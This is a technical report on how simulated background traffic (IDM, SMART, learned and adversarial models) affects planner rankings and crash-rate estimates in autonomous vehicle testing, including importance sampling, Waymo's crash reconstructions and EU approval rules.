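Replacing IDM cars with SMART cars leaves the planners' ranking unchanged in both sets of scenes. The switch slightly lowers every score in random scenes and raises every score in interactive ones, much as in nuPlan's ordinary driving and lane changes. The ranking depends more on the scenes, since PPO is far ahead of PDM-Closed in interactive scenes but behind it in random ones.

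The study also tested a deliberately cautious traffic model. In random scenes, all five planners scored lowest in this traffic, because slow, yielding cars can block the way to the destination. Passive traffic may prevent collisions but make trips harder to complete, so whether it raises or lowers a score depends on how the scoring formula weighs the two effects.

Distelzweig and colleagues did not include traffic lights or stop signs, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary signalled junctions. But the results suggest that a developer choosing between planners should consider scene selection at least as carefully as the choice between IDM and SMART.

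### A different learned model gives a different answer

Peng and colleagues also replaced nuPlan's IDM cars, but with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. At each step, the program rates every car by its distance from the ego vehicle and how much their speeds and directions differ. The diffusion model makes the highest-rated cars react, and the rest replay their recordings.

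The two studies overlap enough to compare several planners. Hagedorn and colleagues used Val14, while Peng and colleagues' results below come from a different random selection of the same 14 scene types.

| Planner | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Random selection, IDM | Random selection, nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 94 | 80 | 76 | 76 | 94 |
| IDM planner | 76 | 77 | 77 | 72 | 71 |
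| PDM-Closed | 93 | 93 | 89 | 92 | 91 |
| PlanTF | 85 | 77 | 72 | 79 | 85 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 83 | 78 | 83 | 88 |

PlanTF and Diffusion Planner each lost about five points when SMART replaced the IDM, but gained five or six with the learned traffic in nuPlan-R. Both studies describe their new traffic as more realistic, so IDM traffic does not always overestimate planners' performance, and whether scores rise or fall depends on which model replaces it.

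The nuPlan-R scores are close to those under log replay, probably because many of its cars replay the log. Each reactive car also has a goal, and if that goal comes from the recording, it will draw the car back towards its recorded movement. Planners trained to imitate recorded driving should do well in such traffic, since the scene still looks like their training data.

The difference is large enough to change the ranking on hard scenes. Diffusion Planner rose from 69 to 76 and PlanTF from 60 to 73, overtaking PDM-Closed, which fell from 75 to 67. Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that learned planners are better at interaction. But the benchmark's developers chose these scenes because PDM-Closed did badly in them. Distelzweig and colleagues criticise this selection method because it builds one planner's weaknesses into the test.

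Peng and colleagues offer evidence that their cars resemble recorded traffic more closely than IDM cars do. Their distribution of time-to-collision was much closer to the recorded one than the IDM's was, and their paths were almost as varied as those in the recordings. The rate of collisions with the ego vehicle fell from 2.33% with the IDM to 1.45%. But these figures include replayed cars, which match the recording automatically, so they overstate how well the reactive cars match it.

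### Why the recorded human drive loses points

A human driver's recorded trip scored 94 under log replay, 80 among IDM cars and 76 among SMART cars. The ego vehicle repeated the same movements in all three tests, so the lower scores came from changes in the surrounding cars, not from worse driving.

When traffic is replayed from the log, other road users are where the human driver saw them, so the driver's recorded decisions still make sense. When IDM controls the traffic, a vehicle that moved away from a light in the recording may still be waiting there. A human driver would have slowed down, but the recorded ego vehicle continues and may hit it. This is the reverse of the earlier problem with log replay, because now the ego vehicle does not react to changes in the traffic.

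The result is a simple check on a traffic model. If the ego vehicle repeats the recording, the other cars should still behave compatibly with it, and the score should stay fairly close to 94. Some loss is reasonable, since another driver could have acted differently that day and the real driver would have adjusted. But SMART lost four points more than the IDM, which is surprising for a model that is supposed to match the recording more closely.

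One explanation is that IDM cars brake for an ego vehicle directly ahead of them, which reduces the effect of the mismatch. More active SMART cars may leave less room for an ego vehicle that can't adapt. SMART's errors may also lower the score, since in ReactSim-Bench, SMART cars still caused some avoidable collisions when the ego vehicle departed from its logged trajectory.

Traffic can also pass this check without reacting well. Log replay gives 94 by construction, and nuPlan-R gives the same result while replaying many of its cars. The check can detect a model that changes a scene too much when the ego vehicle does nothing new, but it doesn't test how the model responds when the ego vehicle behaves differently.

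### A test that also emptied the road

In their AETHER experiments, Li and colleagues also tested a more drastic change of traffic, replacing all recorded vehicles with three IDM cars, each with a desired speed of 10 m/s. This changed whether an episode ended in a collision in 52% of UniAD's episodes and 45% of TransFuser's, compared with 5% and 6% in repeats with no changes. UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59.

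A road with three other cars is easier to drive on than one with normal traffic, so the higher score may have little to do with how the other cars behave. AETHER's usual traffic also relies on the IDM for braking, so the test compares two uses of the IDM. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test "bounds rather than isolates" the effect of the traffic model.

The test is still useful for comparing parts of a simulator. Removing the network that repairs AETHER's camera images changed 10% to 15% of outcomes, far fewer than changing the traffic did. A developer who improves the images but leaves only a few cars on the road may therefore miss a larger source of error.

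### Whether SMART is closer to real traffic

The claim that tests with IDM traffic overestimate planners' performance assumes that SMART is closer to real driving than the IDM is. Hagedorn and colleagues support this assumption with realism scores of 0.76 for SMART and 0.62 for the IDM, which they took from other publications. Distelzweig and colleagues scored both models themselves on the same scenes with the same 2024 metric. SMART scored 0.74 and the IDM 0.67, while the recordings scored 0.80.

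This more direct comparison still favours SMART, but by only half as much. SMART's speeds and turns also resemble recorded driving more closely than the IDM's, whereas the earlier figures showed no difference. The SMART model tested here was smaller than the one in nuPlan and was trained on Waymo's data, so the exact scores may not apply to the nuPlan version.

SMART's better realism score makes it a reasonable alternative to the IDM. However, realism scores are weak evidence of how cars react to a new ego vehicle, so SMART's score does not establish that every lower planner score in SMART traffic is more accurate. Researchers have still begun to adopt SMART. For example, *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests a planner among both IDM and SMART cars.

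SMART as used in nuPlan also leaves out much of the variety it learned, because the program always chooses the most probable movement. Suppose 90% of drivers would let the ego vehicle merge and 10% would close the gap. Even if SMART learned those proportions perfectly, its cars would let the ego vehicle merge every time.

A small chance of an unusual movement at each decision adds up over a test. A 15-second run contains 30 half-second decisions. If a car had a 5% chance of making an unusual movement at each one, independently of the others, it would make at least one in about 79% of runs (1 − 0.95³⁰). The program always takes the most probable movement, so it never makes these unusual ones.

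*ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem when simulating several possible futures for a car. Even when the futures began with different movements, choosing the most likely continuation at every step drew them back towards the same dominant behaviour.

SMART traffic can thus make a test more interactive while still leaving out drivers who hesitate, speed up or refuse to yield. Those drivers may be uncommon, but they matter in a safety test. The program that Hagedorn and colleagues released can also choose movements at random, and they list tests with this randomized traffic as future work.

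## Estimating crash rates from simulated traffic

Plausible traffic is not enough to estimate how often a planner will crash, because the answer also depends on how often dangerous situations occur. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, write the crash rate as a sum over every situation x that the ego vehicle could meet:

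P(crash) = Σ P(x) × P(crash | x)

A simulator can measure the second factor by running the planner in each situation. The first factor, the naturalistic prior, comes from the traffic model. Here x is a whole episode, including everything the other drivers do. They respond to the ego vehicle, so a planner that stays in their blind spots will meet more cut-ins than one that doesn't.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard 1,000 times in a million miles of real driving, and the planner crashes in one of every 10,000 such events. These events then lead to 0.1 crashes per million miles. If simulated drivers brake hard only 100 times in a million miles, the estimate is 0.01, which is ten times too low. Simulating more miles narrows the confidence interval but does not correct this error. After 10 billion simulated miles, the developer would have seen about 100 crashes, and the 95% confidence interval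 would be roughly 0.008 to 0.012, far below the true rate of 0.1.

The same error can reverse the ranking of two planners. Suppose close cut-ins happen 500 times per million miles both on the road and in the simulation, and only the simulated frequency of hard braking is wrong.

| Planner | Crashes per 10,000 hard brakings | Crashes per 10,000 close cut-ins | Real crashes per million miles | Simulated crashes per million miles |
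|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Planner A is safer on the road, but in the simulation B crashes less than half as often as A.

### Importance sampling

Even with a perfect prior, direct simulation is slow because almost every run ends without a crash. Importance sampling speeds it up by making dangerous behaviour more common and then correcting for the change. If an episode has natural probability P(x) and the simulator draws it with probability q(x), each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) crashes:

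estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ over crashes of P(x)/q(x)

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run out of 1,000, and the planner crashes in 2% of those runs and in no others. The crash rate is then one in 50,000 runs, so 100,000 runs would produce about two crashes, too few for a useful estimate. If the simulator instead makes the car brake hard in half of all runs, the same number of runs produces about 1,000 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so together they count as about two crashes. The estimate is the same on average, but its typical error falls from about 70% to 3%.

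The estimate is unbiased as long as the simulator can draw every episode that could naturally end in a crash. This means that its average equals the crash rate under the traffic model, which may differ from the rate on real roads. If people really brake hard in one run out of 100, every weight in the example is ten times too small, and so is the estimated crash rate.

### When the natural probability is zero

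Because the basic IDM is deterministic, the acceleration it gives a car has a natural probability of 1, and every other acceleration has a natural probability of 0. A tester can force the car to brake suddenly, but any resulting crash has a weight of 0/q, or zero, where q is the probability of that braking in the test. The tester can still vary the starting gaps and speeds if their natural frequencies are known, but importance sampling cannot account for drivers' lapses of attention because the basic IDM does not model them.

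A set of logs has a similar limit. A simulator that normally picks each of 100,000 recordings with equal probability can instead replay the dangerous ones more often and weight the results to correct for this. But a situation that occurs in one scene out of a million has about a 90% chance of being missing from the set, and its estimated frequency is then zero. If it appears once, its estimated frequency is ten times too high.

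### Traffic sampled from driving records

To avoid these problems, researchers have built traffic models that select actions at random, with probabilities taken from data. For *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) used about 8,200 hours of driving recorded by the University of Michigan at speeds of 20 to 40 m/s, in daylight and on dry roads. They sorted the data by situation, such as following a car at a certain speed and gap, and counted how often drivers took each of 33 actions (left and right lane changes and 31 accelerations). At each step, the simulation selects every driver's action at random, in proportion to the counts for that driver's current situation.

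Small errors in these counts add up during a simulation. Yan and colleagues measured the difference between simulated and recorded traffic on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. For speed, their first version scored 0.79, slightly worse than the 0.76 of an IDM calibrated to the same data. They then adjusted the probabilities so that the long-run distribution of speeds matched the recordings, which reduced the difference to 0.15. For the gaps between cars, the adjusted model scored 0.20 and the IDM 0.66. The IDM cars' speeds and gaps varied much less than those of real drivers.

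They then tested a planner made from the IDM and MOBIL in both kinds of traffic. It drove 5 million runs of 400 metres in each, or about 1.2 million miles.

| Background traffic | Crashes in 5 million runs |
|---|---|
| Calibrated IDM cars in SUMO | 0 |
| Drivers sampled from recorded behaviour | 276 |

By the reliability formula from the start of this report, zero crashes in 5 million runs would give 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 0.6 per million runs. The other traffic produced 55 crashes per million runs. The first bound is statistically sound, but it applies only if every other driver follows the IDM.

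The 276 crashes may not be realistic either. Yan and colleagues compared their traffic's speeds, gaps and lane changes with real driving, but did not compare its crash rate. In situations the recordings do not cover, the simulated drivers follow a calibrated IDM with some random noise and change lanes according to MOBIL. The last moments before a collision are more likely to be missing from the data than steady following, so the simulation may be using the IDM when the choice of model matters most.

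Two further simplifications affect the crash rate. Limiting simulated drivers' braking to 4 m/s² lowers it, because emergency braking by the car ahead then has zero probability in the model of natural driving. Making every lane change take only one second raises it, because the car behind gets less warning than in most real lane changes.

### Changing one driver at a time

Importance sampling weights each simulated drive by multiplying together the weights of all the decisions it changes. If it changes 100 decisions for each of 10 cars, the drive's weight is a product of 1,000 numbers. If each number is randomly about 10% above or below 1, the product will typically differ from 1 by a factor of more than 20 in either direction. A few drives with very large weights then dominate the estimate.

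Feng and colleagues solved this with their naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, which changes the behaviour of at most one car at a time.

1. For each car near the ego vehicle, the program looks up the natural probability of every possible action.
2. It multiplies each probability by an estimate of the chance that the action would lead to a crash with the ego vehicle. The product is high for actions that are both dangerous and reasonably common.
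3. It adds up the products for each car and selects the car with the highest total. If every total is zero, all cars behave naturally.
4. With probability ε, the selected car draws an action from its natural distribution. Otherwise it draws one in proportion to the products from the second step.
5. The program records the ratio of natural to sampled probability and moves the scene forward by one second.

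Because ε is above zero, every natural action remains possible, and the weights can correct for whichever actions the program selects. The program has no access to the planner's workings, so it uses the IDM and MOBIL to predict how the ego vehicle will respond. A poor prediction makes the test slower but does not bias the estimate. The IDM is safer in this role than in setting how often other drivers do something dangerous.

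Feng and colleagues tested two planners on a simulated highway, one made from the IDM and MOBIL and the other trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of 400-metre runs needed to estimate the crash rate to the same precision.

| Planner | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in adversarial traffic | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 513,000 |
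| Reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | 1.54 million |

The program changed fewer than 2% of nearby cars' actions, yet the tests needed about 500 times fewer runs for the first planner and 6,000 times fewer for the second. For the second planner, the weighted rates of five types of crash agreed with those in natural traffic.

This agreement confirms that the method reproduces the traffic model's crash rate, but not that the model is right. American drivers average 479,000 miles between highway crashes, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the first planner is about as safe as a human driver. But in Yan and colleagues' simulation, a planner also made from the IDM and MOBIL crashed about once every 4,500 miles, more than 100 times as often as American drivers. The same research group built both traffic models using data from the same recording programmes. The planners' settings may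 have differed, and some details of the simulations, such as the time between decisions, did differ. Even so, simulating traffic with realistic speeds and gaps evidently does not guarantee a realistic crash rate.

Another result raises doubts about the natural traffic. In 2,000 km of simulated driving, no car cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of either planner. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such events, but the simulated road carried about 1,360 vehicles per hour in each lane, or one every 2.6 seconds on average. At that spacing, a driver who moves between two cars should often end up less than 1.5 seconds ahead of the one behind. The model may therefore make close cut-ins too rare, and importance sampling would reproduce that error.

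### Learning from the critical moments

A later method, dense reinforcement learning, trains a neural network to decide when a background car should do something dangerous. Ordinary training is inefficient because almost no moment of a drive affects whether a crash follows. According to *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the method solves this by removing the moments that are not safety-critical and joining those that are. Michigan Engineering (2023) reports that training on only the critical data lets test vehicles encounter a larger number of rare events in less time.

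*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the resulting speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times. At the upper end, a test that would otherwise take a billion miles takes 10,000 miles. A faster test doesn't reduce the need for a good prior, because the network still needs a natural probability for each dangerous action.

### Fitting traffic to real crashes

Unlike the IDM, which crashes too rarely, traffic models that learn by imitating recorded drivers tend to crash too often. Recordings contain few close calls, so the models learn little about how people avoid a collision at the last moment. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralNDE, a model intended to correct this. It was built for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors recorded every vehicle.

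A neural network predicts a range of possible movements for each car, and the program draws one at random. If the chosen movements would lead to a collision, the program lets it happen with a set probability and otherwise passes the scene to a second network that moves the cars apart. Without this second network, the crash rate would be several orders of magnitude too high.

In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. This close match is not a successful prediction, because the researchers adjusted the probability of letting a collision happen until the rates agreed. After each trial they calculated

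new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

For example, if a probability of 1% produced 5 crashes per 10,000 km, the next trial would use 0.24%. Each type of crash, such as rear-end or sideswipe, then gets its own probability, so the match in crash types also results from fitting.

Better evidence comes from statistics that the researchers did not adjust directly. The distribution of crash severity was similar in simulated and real traffic. Near misses also matched well, both in the distance between vehicles and in the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. These checks suggest that the model captures more than the crash total, although they cover only one roundabout.

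The target crash rate may be too low. The real-world data on crash types and severities come from police reports, and the crash rate probably does too. Police do not hear about every minor collision, while the simulator counts a crash whenever the outlines of two cars overlap.

To extend the model beyond one roundabout, Yan and colleagues connected a roundabout to a four-way junction. They used NeuralNDE only at these two places, while the IDM and a lane-change rule controlled the cars on the roads between them. This method can simulate a large network without recordings of every street, but it will produce too few rear-end crashes on the connecting roads. The experiment could not reveal this shortage because its "real" traffic was also simulated, using SUMO.

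### Giving simulated drivers human errors

Another approach adds specific mistakes to otherwise normal drivers. In TeraSim, each kind of dangerous behaviour has a condition that can trigger it, an action and a probability. For example, a car might become a candidate for a rear-end crash when the vehicle ahead is within 20 metres and at least 5 m/s slower. Sun and colleagues set the probabilities so that the overall accident rate matches real crash data.

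*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler mechanism in the same simulator. At each step, every driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Depending on where this happens, it can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a failure to give way or a rear-end crash. The approach draws on a US crash survey that traced 41% of crashes to failures to notice something, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor control of the vehicle and 7% to sleep.

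In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, with its junctions, roundabouts and main road. They ran the simulation, compared the number of crashes of each type with real statistics, and raised or lowered the probability of each driver error, at most halving or doubling it in one round. They repeated this until the crash types matched. Human drivers in the simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. As with NeuralNDE, this agreement comes from fitting. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

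A correct crash rate among human drivers does not fully determine the prior, because most crashes happen only when one driver makes a mistake and another fails to avoid the collision. The two invented models below both match the real rate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per million miles | 30 | 6 |
| Share that other human drivers avoid | 90% | 50% |
| Crashes among human drivers per million miles | 3 | 3 |
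| Crashes for a planner that avoids 99% of others' errors | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The planner's estimated crash rate differs by a factor of five between the two models. The first produces 27 near misses per million miles and the second produces 3, so the near-miss data from the Ann Arbor roundabout are especially valuable for telling the models apart. The comparison at Mcity covers the rate, type and location of crashes.

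Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated that it crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An early version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports about 3,500 test episodes and 936 hours of computing. The tests uncovered a fault that made the software stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault.

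The main conclusion does not depend on an accurate prior. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a person. But the same error would make a system close to human performance look much safer or much more dangerous than a human driver.

The formula for the dangerous car's behaviour in Part I also appears to contain an error. It omits the natural distribution and sets ε to 3,000, although Feng and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.5. With the printed formula, the probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1. The text describes the original mixture, so this may only be a misprint, but without the natural distribution, the estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

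### Adversarial tests without a prior

Many researchers look for failures without estimating how often they would happen. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of corner cases, which are rare and high-risk situations, and found that 80% aimed to identify or generate them. In a typical method, a program repeatedly changes a background car's movements and keeps the changes that bring it closer to a collision with the ego vehicle.

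Such a search can reveal a serious fault in far fewer runs than natural traffic. But the share of runs that end in a crash depends on both the search and the planner. In Feng and colleagues' adversarial traffic, the planner trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 4.6% of runs. After weighting, its estimated rate was one crash in 1.54 million miles, or roughly one in 6 million runs. This conversion requires knowing how probable the simulated events are in natural traffic.

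A program that earns a reward for any collision may also produce crashes that no driver could avoid. Yang and colleagues give the examples of a car that drives into the ego vehicle's side and one that changes lanes immediately in front of it. To limit such cases, they calculate how much room the ego vehicle needs. If it is closing at speed Δv on a car that keeps a constant speed, and can brake at most at rate b, their formula for the distance below which a crash is unavoidable simplifies to

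d = Δv² / (2b)

A car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle moving at constant speed needs 6.25 metres to avoid a crash if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver takes half a second to react, the car needs another 5 metres. Yang and colleagues add a little more because the ego vehicle may accelerate during the reaction time. Their program rewards background cars mainly for entering the zone where the ego vehicle can avoid a crash only by responding quickly. The average cut-in distance was about 5% longer than with existing methods.

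This makes the test fairer to the planner, but a cut-in that a planner can survive isn't necessarily common. In a separate test of basic skills, Liu and colleagues used recorded driving to judge how common such situations are. For cut-ins, they extracted 11,701 examples from a public dataset and calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake in each possible test. They rated a test as high-risk if fewer than 1% of recorded cut-ins needed such hard braking, and excluded it if it required harder braking than any human driver in the data had managed. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in tests but collided in 71% of runs in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

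The 71% figure shows that the software lacks an important skill, but it is not a crash rate, because the researchers deliberately chose more of the difficult cases. The exclusion rule also removes some crashes that a planner might avoid by reacting faster or braking harder than the recorded drivers, so avoiding them does not improve the planner's result.

A test of driving skill can reasonably leave out unavoidable crashes, but an estimate of the crash rate must include them as often as they occur in real traffic. Even if braking cannot prevent a collision once another car has cut in, the planner may have been able to avoid it ten seconds earlier by not staying in that driver's blind spot.

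## Replayed crashes, company safety claims and regulation

Developers can also take dangerous situations from police files instead of generating them with a traffic model. These files record mistakes that people really made, but someone still has to decide what the other driver does when the tested car behaves differently from the original one. Waymo published two studies a few months apart, one in which the other driver never reacts and one in which a model of human reflexes determines the reaction.

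### How Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes reported between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, an area where Waymo's driverless taxis operate. They obtained records for 92 of the crashes and dropped one because the road had changed too much.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, for some cars, data recorders. The firm did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why. Each reconstruction gives the vehicles' paths and speeds before impact, much as a log does, but experts inferred them afterwards from the available evidence.

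In the study, the initiator is the road user whose unexpected action started the crash, and the responder is the one who had to react. These labels do not assign legal fault. Waymo's software replaced one driver at a time. It replaced only drivers of cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. These limits left 72 crashes and 91 simulations, 52 with the software as initiator and 39 as responder.

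### Making the two vehicles meet

When new software replaces the driver in a replayed crash, it can avoid the collision without reacting to anything, just by arriving at a different time. For example, suppose the original driver was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone, 100 metres before a junction. A car that keeps to the limit would arrive about 1.5 seconds later. By then, a vehicle crossing at 10 m/s would be 15 metres further on, and the two would not collide.

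Scanlon and colleagues prevented this by realigning each scene.

1. They found where the original driver began to brake or swerve, if at all.
2. They extended both parties' earlier motion as if neither had noticed the other, and located the point where they would collide.
3. They simulated Waymo's car without the other party and timed its start so that it would reach that point at the same moment.
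4. They moved the start back until the other party was out of sensor range, then ran the scene with both present and let the software react.

The study therefore measures how well the software handles a conflict that has already been set up, not how often the conflict would arise. Scanlon and colleagues note that some drivers may have turned when they did because the oncoming car was speeding, so a slower car might never have come into conflict with them.

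When it was unclear exactly when a light turned amber, the researchers tried every plausible time in half-second steps and reported the worst result. They also ran each case five times and kept the worst result, although whether a case ended in a crash never varied between runs.

### Results by role

| Type of crash | Initiator, avoided | Responder, avoided | Responder, less severe | Responder, unchanged |
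|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 36 of 36 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |
| Rear-end | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 52 of 52 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is due in large part to the design of the test. The software stopped at red lights that the original drivers had run, and stayed in its lane where they had drifted off the road. A much simpler system that obeyed signals and followed its lane would have passed many of the same tests. The left turns across oncoming traffic were more demanding, because the software had to choose a safe gap.

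The responder results are more informative. The software avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%). Treating the 39 crashes as a random sample of similar ones gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 91%. The software made four of the others less severe. In all four, another vehicle turned left across its path, and its impact speed was 13 to 35 mph, compared with 39 to 51 mph for the original drivers. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one of these crashes, but only from 48% to 37% in another.

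In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software never steered sharply or braked harder than half the acceleration of gravity (4.9 m/s²). Scanlon and colleagues suggest that such mild driving may have prevented fatal crashes because the original drivers were inattentive, or because errors in the reconstructions made the crashes too easy to avoid. Most simulations also left out surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the software's view.

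### What an unresponsive driver can show

In the simulation, the other party in each conflict took no evasive action, even if the real person had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues consider this assumption generally conservative, since many drivers try to avoid an imminent crash. If the software can avoid the crash without the other driver's help, it can usually still avoid it when that driver brakes or swerves.

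There are exceptions, because a driver who reacts can be more dangerous than one who doesn't. In an invented example, Waymo's car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from a left-turning car that will clear the lane in 2.5 seconds. If Waymo's car brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 37.5 metres in that time and passes just behind. If the turning driver instead panics and stops across the lane after 1.5 seconds, and the software takes another half second to brake harder, Waymo's car is then 8 metres away at 12 m/s. It has to brake at 9 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is close to the limit on a dry road.

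The three replayed rear-end crashes are credible, unlike the false collisions that log replay often produces. In each one, the software behaved much as the original driver had, stopping at a light, setting off from one or driving at a steady speed, and the recorded follower had hit a car that was behaving this way.

In 12 of the avoided crashes, the software braked or steered its car hard, and a real car close behind might have hit it. The simulated roads were mostly empty, so such a crash could not show up, and "avoided" means only that the software did not collide with the original party.

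The sample also contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it excludes situations that people handle easily but the software does not. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of the system's effect on safety.

Waymo's more confident public account, *Replaying real life* (2021), states that the software avoided or mitigated "100% of crashes" except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind. That is correct for these simulations, but the exception covers all three crashes that the software failed to avoid or mitigate. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) described the research as "intended to prove that its robot drivers are safer than humans", at a time when companies were trying to persuade consumers and regulators. The simulations support the narrower claim that the software would probably have prevented most of these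 particular deaths.

### After the safety driver takes over

In Waymo's other study, Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the trained operators in the company's test cars had not taken control. They analysed 6.1 million miles driven with operators around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles, and counted 47 contacts of any severity, 18 real and 29 simulated.

Each simulation used the software version that the car had been running on the day of the takeover. Other road users repeated their recorded motion unless it overlapped with the simulated car's path, in which case a model of human collision avoidance controlled them. More than 99.9% of takeovers ended without a simulated contact.

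The model assumes that people respond when something happens that they didn't expect, for example when the car ahead brakes for no visible reason. Waymo calibrated the model to recorded collisions and near misses, and uses different versions for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The model only has to predict a few seconds of behaviour, which is much easier than simulating a whole drive.

Waymo used a deterministic version of the model for the published count, so each situation produced exactly one response, which can distort the total. In an invented example, the driver of the car behind has 1.5 seconds to start braking in each of 1,000 takeovers, and 2% of drivers would take longer, causing 20 collisions on average. A model that always responds after one second would produce no collisions, and one that always responds after 1.6 seconds would produce 1,000. Schwall and colleagues suggest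 assigning each outcome a probability instead. They warn that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that a distracted driver might have caused others that the simulation missed.

Another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car in 14 of the 18 real contacts but only one of the 29 simulated ones. The human model may brake better than real drivers do. Another possibility is that operators rarely take over before a rear-end collision, since they can do little about a car approaching from behind, and a collision without a takeover counts as real. The published totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they leave out the number of overlaps that the model removed.

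Schwall and colleagues did not apply the model to every driver. One night, a driver came towards a Waymo car on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo car stops, and the other car continues along its recorded path and hits it at 29 mph. The researchers gave the other driver no evasive action because they judged from the circumstances that the driver was badly impaired or tired. If they had assumed an alert driver, the event might not have counted as a collision.

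Five of the eight most serious contacts, those severe enough to set off an airbag, were simulated, so the choice of human model affects the most important part of the record. All eight involved an error by another road user, so a simulation in which other drivers never make mistakes would have missed the situations that led to them.

### A model driver as the standard

Developers also use models of human driving to set a standard for the tested vehicle. Testers put a reference driver in place of the vehicle's software in the same conflict and compare the two results. The reference driver does not control the surrounding traffic. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes such a reference model separately from the model Waymo uses to predict what other road users will do.

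Simulated drivers around the tested car make the software look safer if they are unrealistically attentive, because they prevent collisions. The same assumption about the reference driver makes the software look worse, because it then has to meet a higher standard than ordinary people do.

Waymo's reference driver, called NIEON, is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note that no human drives so consistently. They placed NIEON and Waymo's software in 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes.

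| Result | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software prevented only two more collisions than NIEON, too few to show that it generally prevents more than an attentive driver would. Its injury figures were also better. Scanlon and colleagues add that the software reduced the risk further than NIEON in every event, but this can't be literally true, because both must have prevented the collision in at least six of the 16.

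The 16 conflicts also appear to come from the 2021 study. Excluding the 20 crashes that the software avoided by mild driving and the three rear-end crashes leaves 16 responder cases, of which the software avoided 12 and made four less severe. If these are the same simulations, the results in a paper from April 2026 come from software from February 2021. The comparison would also leave out the 20 cases in which the software avoided an emergency, and would not show whether NIEON could have done the same.

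### What European rules require of a simulation

The European Union's rules for approving automated driving systems also set standards for the tested vehicle. According to the text of Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex, a vehicle closing at 30 km/h on one that cuts in must avoid a collision if the time-to-collision is above 0.94 seconds, a distance of about 8 metres. This applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For closing speed Δv in metres per second, the published limits fit the formula

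time-to-collision = Δv / (2 × 6) + 0.25

which corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after an effective delay of a quarter of a second. If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the vehicle may brake more gently, and the limit at 30 km/h rises to 1.9 seconds.

Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria for overall safety. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that manufacturers must consider any available accident data and the performance of competent and careful human drivers. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of a criterion. By the reliability formula from the start of this report, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this criterion. A manufacturer that uses simulation to make up the missing hours also needs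 evidence that dangerous events are as frequent in its simulated traffic as on real roads.

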